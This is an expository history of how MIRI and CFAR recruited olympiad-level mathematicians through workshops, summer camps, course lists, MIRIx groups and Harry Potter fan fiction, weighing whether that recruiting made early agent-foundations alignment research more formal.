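# How MIRI and CFAR recruited mathematicians in the 2010s, and how far this made early AI alignment research formal

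## The organisations, the competitions and the question

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of it, teaches techniques for reasoning and making decisions. During the 2010s both tried to recruit mathematically talented people. They held research workshops and summer camps, and volunteers close to them gave winners of mathematical olympiads copies of a long Harry Potter fan fiction. In the same years MIRI's own research consisted largely of definitions and theorems about idealised reasoners, while most AI researchers elsewhere were building and testing programs. Recruiting mathematicians may have made the research more formal, the formal research may have led the organisations to seek mathematicians, or both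 may have had the same cause.

### MIRI up to its change of course

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until January 2013. "Singularity" here means the upheaval that might follow once machines become smarter than people. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute stated on its early tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital, for an AI that has humane values and keeps them while it rewrites itself. Until about 2014 MIRI called the technical work on this problem "Friendly AI research".

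For its first four years the institute was effectively Yudkowsky alone. He never went to college, as Horgan notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and taught himself the subjects he wrote about. In 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality. The institute gained an executive director in 2004 and moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. By 2006 most of its effort was going into outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 started LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of them. The forum also helped the institute recruit, and many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first come across the institute there.

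The published research of this period was thin. MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a self-assessment by its director, lists the public Friendly AI output of 2000 to 2012 as a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. It adds that Yudkowsky had made far more progress than he had published. Outsiders could not check that claim, but it matters for the history because the review dates early versions of many of MIRI's later research problems to his work between 2003 and 2009.

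Mathematics was one of several plans at the Singularity Institute. Its *Research Areas* (2011) lists among its aims a mathematical formalisation of "Friendly AI" and a decision theory for systems that modify their own code. It also lists a simulated world for training AI systems, safe operating systems, and the use of Lojban, an invented language with a logical grammar, for talking to machines. The surviving copy is a blogger's repost from April 2011, so the text could be some years older. Ben Goertzel, who led a project to build general AI software, was the institute's director of research until 2010, and parts of the list fit his interests better than Yudkowsky's.

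Luke Muehlhauser joined MIRI as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director from that November until 2015. He was a writer and organiser. *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short profile from the Computer History Museum, mentions his articles on technological forecasting and the cognitive science of rationality. He wrote most of the documents in which MIRI explained whom it wanted to recruit and why. They are unusually frank, but they give one man's account, and he was also raising money.

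Under him the institute gave up its other activities. Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the sale of the Summit and a "pivot to research" after 12 years spent largely on building a movement. In April 2013, as Muehlhauser (2013) reported in *MIRI's April newsletter*, the renamed MIRI celebrated its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute. At the end of 2013 it still had only five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. In so small an organisation, the tastes of one or two people could decide a great deal. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser mattered most, and Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* suggests that they had different jobs. Yudkowsky was to write up open problems, while Muehlhauser and the other staff organised workshops and approached technical people who might attend.

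Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, came to MIRI this way. By working through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses, he learned mathematics quickly enough to attend a workshop in 2013.

### How CFAR separated from MIRI

Anna Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, citing a *New York Times* article, says that Yudkowsky had found people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out what to do about this. A week-long "minicamp" followed in May and June that year, and a longer boot camp over the summer.

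The new organisation filed its articles of incorporation as the Feynman Foundation in July 2011 and took its present name a year later, which may be why EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* dates its founding to 2012. Salamon's cofounders were Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch, a mathematician who later did research at MIRI. In his short account, *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch gives a different motive from the one in the *Times*. He writes about cognitive biases, altruism and group reasoning, and does not mention AI. The two accounts need not conflict, because founders can want different things from the same organisation.

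CFAR was linked to recruiting from the start. MIRI's *Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), which announced the name CFAR, also described a planned camp for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). The report tied the camp both to the spin-off and to MIRI's efforts to "locate elite young math talent" for its research. By the end of 2012 MIRI and CFAR were separate organisations and raised their own money, but they continued to share people and projects. In 2015, for example, CFAR ran a summer fellows programme for MIRI.

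### What agent foundations is about

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers can work on it by training and testing real systems. Agent foundations is a more abstract branch, in which researchers look for mathematical definitions and theorems about how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust the successors it builds.

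Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Suppose a diner has read every price on a long bill but has not added them up. She might sensibly say that the total is 80 per cent likely to be above £200. But under the standard rules of probability, anything that follows from known facts has probability 1, and anything that contradicts them has probability 0. The prices she has read determine the total, so by those rules her 80 per cent is a mistake. The problem is to work out what rules a guess like hers should obey, and how it should change once she has added the first ten lines. A computer with limited time is in the diner's position about most consequences of the information it has, including what its own program will do next.

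*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, is MIRI's main statement of such problems. It covers logical uncertainty, decision theory, realistic models of the world, and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about an agent cleverer than oneself). It also has sections on error-tolerant designs and on specifying values. An abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* justifies work of this sort by analogy with the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903. The equation describes rockets under ideal conditions, but it was a useful step towards understanding how they behave in real conditions.

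*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) divided the institute's open problems into "math problems", which could be stated crisply, and "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody yet knew how to state that way. MIRI hoped to turn all of its philosophy problems into math problems over time, much as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information in 1948. Formality is therefore a matter of degree. Perhaps the most common complaint Muehlhauser heard in 2013 from the researchers he most wanted was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without a lot of effort.

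### What the competitions test

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, to which each country sends up to six contestants. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems and must write out full proofs. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They require no university mathematics, but finding the idea that solves them is difficult. About half the contestants win a medal. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), which began in 2012, has the same format with teams of up to four girls. The William Lowell Putnam competition gives undergraduates in the United States and Canada six hours to solve 12 problems. The maximum score is 120, and in many years the typical contestant scores no more than a point or two.

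All three reward quickness, invention and care in proof, but contest work is only part of what people mean by mathematics. Chen (2016), in *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, separates three activities: training for contest problems, learning university material such as algebra and analysis, and working on open problems. He wanted to defend olympiads against the complaint that they are not relevant to research, but the distinction is also useful to someone hiring researchers. A contestant knows that the problem has a solution, that it takes hours at most, and that the question is the right one, whereas a researcher may spend years on a statement that turns out to be false. MIRI's work had the further difficulty that much of it involved finding the precise question behind a vague worry, which no olympiad requires.

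Even so, MIRI's leaders valued contest results highly. Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) asked for people "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". Some commenters wondered why. An organiser of SPARC defended contests as an early sign of general intelligence. He thought they miss many equally able people but give far fewer false positives than almost any other measure available before a research career begins. He offered no figures. Another commenter guessed that the enthusiasm came from Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist who had become a research associate of the institute. Someone from the institute's side replied, "No, we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul." The reply was joking and from memory, but it suggests that the enthusiasm predated Christiano.

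### The fan fiction

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a novel by Yudkowsky that retells J. K. Rowling's story. In his version, Harry's adoptive father is an Oxford professor, and Harry investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky published it free online in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. Through the story, he teaches many of the ideas about reasoning that he had set out in his essays.

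The novel reached people whom the essays had not. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser (2012) called it one of the institute's best tools for reaching young mathematicians and computer scientists, and said that a surprisingly large share of people in university mathematics and computer science departments read it. He gave no numbers, and a director who meets mainly fans is likely to overestimate that share. There is firmer evidence that several of MIRI's larger donors first encountered the institute through the novel, and that the volunteer featured in the December 2012 newsletter also came to its ideas through HPMOR.

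### Three explanations and how to test them

Why was early alignment research at MIRI so formal? One possible answer is that MIRI recruited mathematicians because its research agenda already required them. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had concluded that nobody could trust a self-modifying AI without understanding it mathematically, so they looked for people who could invent the mathematics. If this is right, precisely stated problems should appear in documents or meetings from before the search for mathematicians. Evidence against it would be early plans that called for other skills, with the mathematical problems appearing only after the mathematicians did. Yudkowsky's request for programmers in 2003 is slight evidence against it, although he may already have had mathematical questions for them.

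Alternatively, the recruits may have shaped the agenda. People work on what they are good at, and olympiad medallists with a week to make progress on a vague subject will probably choose the parts where they can prove things. This explanation would be more plausible if MIRI adopted a research direction that a newcomer had started, and less plausible if newcomers mostly worked on problems that Yudkowsky had framed before they came. Potential recruits could also have influenced the institute before anyone joined. In *mathematicians and mathletes the singularity institute wants*, Muehlhauser invited top scorers at the IMO and the Putnam to help answer strategic questions, including what the institute would have to be like to attract young mathematicians, and he may have acted on their answers.

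Alternatively, a common cause may have produced both the recruiting and the research. One candidate is the culture around LessWrong, which prized both mathematical talent and mathematical argument. Another is the need for academic recognition. MIRI argued in 2013 that a mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views on AI. That is a reason both to choose mathematical problems and to hire mathematicians. The case for a common cause would be stronger if people from the same circles whom MIRI never hired had taken up the same sort of mathematics unprompted. It would be weaker if the recruiting and the research had not changed together, for instance if the camps had kept selecting olympiad students after the research had moved elsewhere.

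The three can all be partly true, and the order of events is one of the main ways to weigh them. These are the dates that matter most:

- March 2010: MIRI, then still the Singularity Institute, holds a decision theory workshop. Yudkowsky, Salamon, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong and Gary Drescher attend, with about a dozen others for part of the time. A mailing list grows out of it, on which mostly people outside MIRI carry the work forward.
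- August 2012: the first SPARC takes place in Berkeley.
- November 2012: four people spend a week at MIRI's first research workshop.
- April 2013: MIRI announces its change of strategy towards mathematical research.
- 2014 to 2015: MIRI sets out its agent foundations agenda.
- 2019: a grant pays for copies of HPMOR for olympiad winners.

It is safe to infer from such a list that books students received in 2019 cannot have influenced an agenda from 2014. Other inferences need more care, because MIRI often wrote its ideas down long after it had them and did not work on them continuously. Yudkowsky had his "timeless" decision theory by about 2005 but did not describe it in much detail until 2009 and 2010. In the summer of 2012, MIRI (2012) told its newsletter readers that he was planning a series on open problems in Friendly AI "after a long hiatus from AI research".

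## Why MIRI said it wanted mathematicians

MIRI said it wanted mathematicians because nobody had yet invented the theory behind a safe AI. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (June 2012), Muehlhauser wrote that much of the work on Friendly AI would require new mathematics, so the institute was recruiting in mathematics and computer science. He preferred young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and better at inventing mathematics. Some commenters doubted that last claim. One cited a 1988 review in which Dean Simonton found that mathematicians' output peaked around the late twenties or early thirties, but that the average quality of a contribution did not vary with age.

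Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, had at first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem, but in *Course recommendations for Friendliness* he told readers that it was "actually mostly a math problem". A colleague explained in the comments that researchers had to turn vague questions about self-reference and decision-making into mathematical ones and then solve them, and that even the first step would probably need new mathematics. The institute was therefore not looking for great programmers at that stage, although Yudkowsky had asked for them in 2003. One reader objected that existing mathematics seemed powerful enough to express most problems. Another replied that only a mathematical theory would be accurate enough, and that people who were not mathematicians were unlikely to produce one. That is a sensible reason to want some mathematicians, but it does little to establish how many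 were needed or who should decide what the theory is about.

### Choosing mathematics over strategy and philosophy

MIRI made its fuller argument in spring 2013, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. It cut back its public outreach, partly because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge had prestige it could not match. That left research, and MIRI compared the kinds it might pay for. Expository papers had served it well, but other people were about to publish good surveys. "Strategic" research, on how AI will develop and what might improve the outcome, was valuable but hard to buy. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written up clearly.

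Some of those people worked at MIRI, so MIRI was partly responsible for the shortage. Its Friendly AI research had the same problem, since Yudkowsky had published little of that either. The case for recruiting mathematicians depends almost entirely on the claim that mathematics is different, because a newcomer can work on a precisely stated problem without first learning the background.

MIRI also called philosophical work on Friendly AI hard to buy, but gave no evidence. Helm's replies to commenters suggest that one reason was MIRI's low opinion of philosophy departments, which would have left it few philosophers it thought worth paying. Helm had searched university handbooks for philosophy and psychology courses to recommend, and thought most of them "so horribly wrong" that he left them out.

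There was still philosophy to do, and MIRI hoped to do it by turning it into mathematics. This approach had respectable precedents, such as Andrei Kolmogorov's definition of complexity and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. MIRI's November 2013 blog post *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* uses causation as its main example. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from observations without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds.

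The post also warns that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. One example is Solomonoff induction, a formal recipe for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Some sophisticated thinkers had called it a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience, but MIRI disagreed. One open problem MIRI described in 2013 was how to get such a reasoner to treat itself as part of the physical world it is predicting.

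The precedents are all successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. The warning also matters for hiring, because if the main danger is a definition that omits something important, MIRI needed people who would notice the omission. Someone good at proving things about a given definition might not.

### Interesting problems and important ones

MIRI's evidence that mathematicians would take up its problems was an anecdote. Its November 2012 workshop had produced a result about how far a logical system can describe its own truths. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft on its blog, several professional mathematicians had read it and commented, including the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post about the draft, was delighted that Gowers and the mathematician John Baez were taking an interest. He expected good results to attract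 talented mathematicians, who would then produce more results.

The episode is good evidence that MIRI could produce mathematics that serious people found interesting. But commenting takes a mathematician little effort, and a question about truth and proof can be clear, open and interesting to Gowers without having any bearing on AI safety.

Yudkowsky came close to conceding this about MIRI's best-known problem, the Löbian obstacle, which is roughly that an agent that acts only on formal proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules. In October 2013, he and Muehlhauser discussed it with three critical friends of the institute: Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the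 meeting, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt asks why Yudkowsky cares about the obstacle, and Yudkowsky answers that it was crisp enough for other people to work on. He adds that it might never come up in the eventual theory of AI, or might have a simple solution that everybody had missed. He valued it because he found it extremely hard to split off any piece of the larger problem that he could hand to someone else.

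He thought that reasoning about oneself mattered a great deal for an AI that rewrites its own code, and the obstacle was a way to start working on that. He had chosen the general subject for its importance, but he chose this particular problem largely because others could work on it. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that the obstacle was not a big one, and had always taken this to mean that it was small.

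Choosing problems to attract collaborators could tilt the research towards logic and away from human values, even if nobody at MIRI believed that logic mattered more. Steinhardt was much more excited about a different question, which he had heard from Christiano. It asked how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire the goals it was supposed to serve if it did not already know them. Yudkowsky agreed that there were problems like this which nobody could solve even with infinite computing power, but said that they were "not as crisp".

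MIRI's researchers also had reasons for using logic that did not depend on recruitment. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, one of them accepted that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but expected any general AI to be uncertain about things it lacked the time to deduce. A theory of how to reason under that limit might make it easier to design systems whose workings people understand.

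### Motives that MIRI did not publish

At the October meeting Muehlhauser said his reasons for the change of strategy differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. He agreed that somebody had to start making technical progress, but he also expected to learn about strategy from trying to solve the technical problems. He had noticed, too, that technical work attracted "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategic work did ("g" is psychologists' symbol for general intelligence). He wanted the smartest people in the world to think about strategy as well, and was getting some workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI.

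MIRI had not given that reason in its public strategy six months earlier. A published plan shows which arguments an organisation was willing to make in public, and by when. It cannot show which argument decided the matter, or whether MIRI went on to invite the people it had described. In this case, the two people who mattered most had different reasons.

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky saw two ways to get more people working on the problem: getting mathematicians interested and winning over academics in Steinhardt's field. Muehlhauser said that engaging academics was already a large part of what he tried to do each day. Karnofsky then advised MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention.

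The choice of workshops over hiring also affected the research. MIRI was short of money for salaries, and it expected a typical workshop to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000. It preferred to try several formats and many people before committing to anyone, which was a reasonable way to spend a small budget. The stated purpose of the April 2013 workshop was to find out which problems were most tractable and which researchers were most likely to contribute. MIRI could not learn these things separately, because how tractable a problem looked depended on who worked on it and for how long. With mathematicians working for one to three weeks, the problems that did best were probably those on which mathematicians could make quick progress.

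### What Muehlhauser had learned a year later

Early in 2014 Muehlhauser still believed that people could work on many of MIRI's problems without sharing its worries. For every open problem that Yudkowsky had described, Muehlhauser had found earlier related work by people outside MIRI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, had written in 2003 about programs that improve themselves. Researchers could treat many of the problems as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science, with no mention of Friendly AI.

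However, such researchers had contributed less than he had hoped. The workshops had introduced many new people to the problems, but little independent work followed. In a January 2014 conversation with Steinhardt, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, he said that people working "just for a math journal" choose different parts of a problem, and could spend all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about without producing anything of value to it. He added that by far the most new progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the answer.

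This weakens the case for mathematicians considerably. If mathematicians need to care about Friendly AI to be useful, MIRI still had to persuade them of its unusual views, which was the work that crisp problems were meant to save. It also brought Muehlhauser back towards his position of June 2012, when he wrote in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* that he wanted "superhero mathematicians" who would be deeply concerned about AI risk as well as extremely intelligent. He had not simply changed his mind twice, because in 2012 he was describing a core team and in 2013 he hoped to reach outside collaborators with crisp problems. But the collaborators turned out to need more of the team's convictions than he had expected.

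His evidence has a weakness of its own. For most of the review in which he reported these lessons, he defined Friendly AI research as whatever Yudkowsky considered it to be. People who already shared Yudkowsky's view of the problem were more likely to do work that counted as progress by that standard, and many of them had also been thinking about the problem for longer.

### Whether outsiders asked for more formality

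Muehlhauser offered the January conversation with Steinhardt as an example of top researchers' common complaint that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough. The complaint looks like outside pressure to become more mathematical, but Steinhardt did not ask for more formality in that conversation. He complained that much of Yudkowsky's writing was neither clear nor concise, and said he did not expect decision theory to be relevant to AI safety. He also doubted that anyone needed to prove AI systems safe.

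Steinhardt did want formal work of another kind. He said that specialists in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. The hard part was writing requirements that match what people intuitively want, and few researchers tried because they knew it was hard and saw no good approach. He recommended starting with existing software and moving gradually towards more complex systems. Muehlhauser was sympathetic and thought that program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, might even be more useful than "the decision theory stuff", though he was not sure. MIRI's director was thus less committed to its mathematical agenda than the prominence of that work suggests.

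The two sides had disagreed about formality at the October meeting, with MIRI's side asking for more of it. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought this happened too rarely to rely on, and that MIRI had to make a problem so precise that it was already 50 or 80 per cent solved before anyone else could take it on.

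The answers to Muehlhauser's 2012 appeal to olympiad and Putnam high scorers are better evidence of outside influence. A reply under *Mathematicians and mathletes*, evidently from someone at the institute, reports what the respondents said it would need to attract people like them. Most often they wanted it to have already produced technical results, or to have a couple of appealing colleagues. Few cared about peer review. They seemed to want a sign that the institute in particular could make progress on such problems. In 2013 MIRI made technical results its priority, which is consistent with having taken the advice. But the reply warns that people are often wrong about their own motives, and the institute was also collecting other kinds of data. The advice may have confirmed a decision that Yudkowsky favoured anyway.

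### The course list

MIRI's most practical statement of whom it wanted was a web page called "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers", which went live in March 2013. Helm's version on LessWrong has 22 subjects, each with a reason for studying it:

| Area | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Logic and foundations | Set theory, mathematical logic, incompleteness and undecidability, metamathematics, model theory, category theory |
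| Other mathematics | Discrete mathematics, linear algebra, numerical analysis |
| Probability | Combinatorics and discrete probability, Bayesian modelling, probability theory |
| Computing | Functional programming, algorithms, computability and complexity, quantum computing, parallel computing, program verification |
| Minds and AI | Cognitive science, heuristics and biases, machine learning, artificial intelligence |

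MIRI's reasons often involved self-reference. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and Helm wrote that an AI that keeps improving itself would have to get round them. He also recommended studying machine learning and standard AI, but warned that readers would find no general theory of intelligence there and would have to go "back to mathematics" to build one. His extra reading included HPMOR, which people could start before any of the courses.

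Much of university mathematics is missing, including topology and number theory. Of the four olympiad topics, only combinatorics appears by name. An IMO medallist would therefore have known few of the subjects MIRI thought necessary, so MIRI must have valued the medal as a sign of ability. One commenter pointed out that game theory and social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, were also missing. Another thought researchers should study how the brain implements human values.

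By the end of 2013, about a dozen people had contacted MIRI about the page, which drew more visitors than MIRI's page for donors. Soares is the only person MIRI named as having got into a workshop by studying the list. His is a clear case of the agenda influencing whom MIRI recruited and even how he was trained, but it is only one case. MIRI later replaced the list with a research guide. A reader of *MIRI research guide* remarked that the old list had many more courses, especially in computer science, and that the new one had no book on AI. If these lists fairly reflect the agenda, it moved further towards mathematics after the recruiting began.

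### The work that came before the recruits

Several of MIRI's problems were nevertheless older than its search for olympiad medallists. Muehlhauser's review traces them to work done from 2003 to 2009. Yudkowsky did part of it with Marcello Herreshoff, and Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay joined in for the summer of 2006. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009, almost four years before they published a paper on it, and one of the methods in that paper also dates from that earlier period.

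Muehlhauser arrived in 2011, so he was relying on other people's memories for most of this, but some of it is on the public record. Yudkowsky's accounts of his 2005 decision theory and de Blanc's technical papers of 2009 and 2011 all appeared before the first research workshop. The outsiders who carried on the work of the March 2010 workshop, such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, had taken up this kind of problem without working at MIRI. That is some evidence for a common cause in the culture around LessWrong, though MIRI had supplied the forum and the workshop.

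Before the mathematicians arrived in 2012, MIRI already had its questions and believed they should become mathematical, but it had not yet turned most of them into statements that anyone could try to prove. Yudkowsky's publications from 2001 to 2008 described no problem as precisely as the papers of 2013 did, and Helm's colleague admitted that most of the open problems were still philosophy when the institute was already asking for mathematicians. The newcomers could therefore still influence how the problems were stated. Even the early work was not Yudkowsky's alone, since Herreshoff was working with him during the years when many of the problems first took shape.

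## Who attended the workshops and what they did afterwards

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász met for a week in November 2012 for MIRI's first research workshop. It was an experiment, and because it produced the result about truth that Timothy Gowers commented on, MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. The 2013 workshops are the best evidence of whom MIRI recruited, because MIRI's web page *Research Workshops* lists the participants, most with their employer or university.

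### How a workshop ran

Each of the 2013 workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems MIRI wanted solved. Participants spent the remaining time working on the problems, and afterwards wrote up what they had found. In total, 42 people attended, including seven who came only for the first day of a workshop. MIRI estimated that the tutorials introduced about 35 of the 42 to problems they did not know well.

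The April workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five could stay throughout. They worked on several problems at once. In July, eight people spent a week on a narrower subject and, in MIRI's judgement, made less progress per day. Eleven people met in September to work on decision theory. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted the November workshop in Oxford, and 13 people continued that workshop's work in Berkeley in December.

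Yudkowsky brought a draft paper on the Löbian obstacle to the April workshop, revised it heavily because of the progress made there, and published it in June. Abram Demski, from the University of Southern California, described the main result of the July workshop in a blog post. Seven short technical reports followed the December workshop.

The tutorials gave MIRI a lot of control over how participants first understood the problem. A mathematician who had never thought about Friendly AI learned MIRI's version of the problem, then had a few days to make progress on it. Participants had more say over methods. The three lines of work that advanced most in April came from Christiano, Patrick LaVictoire and Benya Fallenstein, none of whom was on MIRI's staff. In September, participants also helped decide what the precise questions were, since part of their work was to think up "well-posed problems"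 in decision theory.

### The researchers of 2013

Thirty-five researchers took part in the five workshops. Fifteen of them (43 per cent) had a PhD: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three were women. Three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. The others were mostly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and independent researchers. Five participants worked at Google. Nearly all participants were under 30.

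This was roughly the age group Muehlhauser had asked for in 2012. After a year of workshops he also wanted more experienced people, because he thought they would know more of the existing results and tools, have better research habits, and have more practice writing for academic journals.

It is harder to tell whether MIRI got the olympiad medallists it had asked for. Christiano, who was one, came to three of the five workshops. MIRI's roster lists affiliations and its statistics count doctorates, but neither shows how many other participants did well at the IMO or the Putnam. MIRI had named contest results as its standard before the workshops began, but did not report how far the participants met it.

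At least eight of the 34 participants other than Yudkowsky already had ties to MIRI or CFAR: Herreshoff, Christiano, Andrew Critch, Daniel Dewey, and four people from the 2010 decision theory workshop or its mailing list (Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev). For these people, the workshops were a way to get more work out of an existing circle rather than to recruit new members, which fits the idea of a common cause behind the recruiting and the research.

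### From application to job

MIRI put an application form online in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227 serious applications, not counting spam and applications from people who plainly could not do mathematical research. It had finished processing 180 of these and judged 60 promising. Of those 60 applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, about a tenth of all serious applicants. About half of the 23, or about 5 per cent of serious applicants, had previously had little or no contact with MIRI.

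The other 12 participants must have come by another route, such as a direct invitation. The April workshop had 12 participants and took place before the form existed, and exactly 23 people first attended a later workshop. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, everyone who first came in July or later had filled in the form, including Dai and Drescher, whom MIRI had known for years. The form would then have been partly a formality, and the figure of one in ten would be a poor measure of how selective MIRI was.

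MIRI hired two of the participants as full-time researchers in spring 2014. Muehlhauser announced the hires at a party in March (*One medical expansion of MIRI*, 2014). Fallenstein, from Bristol, had attended four workshops and contributed to several of their results. Soares had attended only the last one, where he showed he could help in several ways, including as a writer. The two made up 6 per cent of the 34 participants who did not already work for MIRI. They should not be counted as two hires from the 227 applicants, because Fallenstein had first attended in April, before there was an application form.

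The workshops look more productive over a longer period, because several people joined MIRI years after they first attended:

| Researcher | First workshop | Affiliation at the time | Joined MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello Herreshoff | November 2012 | Google | 2017 |
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | University of Bristol | April 2014 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | University of Wisconsin | March 2015 |
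| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | Stanford | August 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley | September 2015 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | By November 2017 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | April 2014 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | UC Los Angeles | December 2015 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | 2017 |

Seven of the 34, about one in five, had joined MIRI by the end of 2017. This count excludes Bárász, who had agreed to join by October 2016 but does not appear on any later MIRI roster.

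Five of the seven who later joined the staff had attended the April workshop, which had 11 participants apart from Yudkowsky. The other two, Soares and Demski, were among the 23 people who first came after MIRI opened applications. The numbers are small, and the April participants had an advantage because some of them worked with Yudkowsky for three weeks. Still, MIRI found most of its research team through personal contact rather than an open search for mathematical talent. If it had simply hired the strongest mathematicians who applied, more of the later group would probably have joined.

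### Local groups and the introductory workshops

MIRI began 2014 with several open problems and very few people to work on them. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), it spent most of its effort that year finding new researchers and making the material easier to learn. It held only one workshop, in May, so that its staff had time to recruit and write up existing results. All nine participants had attended before, so they could skip the tutorials. Eight researchers, including Demski and Garrabrant, also visited Berkeley for days or weeks at a time.

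The main new scheme was MIRIx, under which MIRI paid for workshops that other people organised. Garrabrant and a few others had wanted to run their own version of MIRI's workshops, and MIRI suggested the name. MIRI (2014) announced the scheme in May and invited mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to apply. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI hoped to get more people thinking about the subject, and to find people to invite to its own workshops and perhaps hire. By March 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had been to at least one meeting.

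Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, describes one such meeting at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Four people spent a day on papers by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski about assigning probabilities to logical statements, mostly Christiano's. One participant noticed a connection with quantum logic and persuaded Eisenstat that type theory, a branch of logic that programmers also use, was worth looking into. Eisenstat concluded that first-order logic was most important for the group to learn, because all of this work used it, and offered to give lectures on it.

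The discussion became formal without anyone from MIRI present. But MIRI's researchers and associates had written the papers, and Soares had recommended the textbook that Eisenstat passed on to the others, so the agenda determined what newcomers learned even at a distance. Eisenstat needed little persuading, since he had already done research in mathematical logic as a student. Three months later he attended his first workshop in Berkeley.

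Other MIRIx meetings were less mathematical. FHI hosted one in Oxford on the technical agenda for AI safety, which produced strategic ideas as well as technical ones. Christiano and Dewey attended, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. But in the Los Angeles group, Garrabrant, Demski and four others wrote a mathematical paper on logical uncertainty, and one of them, Evan Lloyd, presented it at a conference in 2016. MIRI discontinued MIRIx as of 2024. According to MIRI, public communication and policy became its top priority that year.

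In summer 2015 MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops in Berkeley. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. The same four MIRI researchers (Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire) attended all six, with five to seven guests each time. Of the 40 guests, 35 had never been to one of MIRI's research workshops. The guests included academic philosophers, graduate students, software engineers and George Hotz, a well-known hacker who was working at an AI company.

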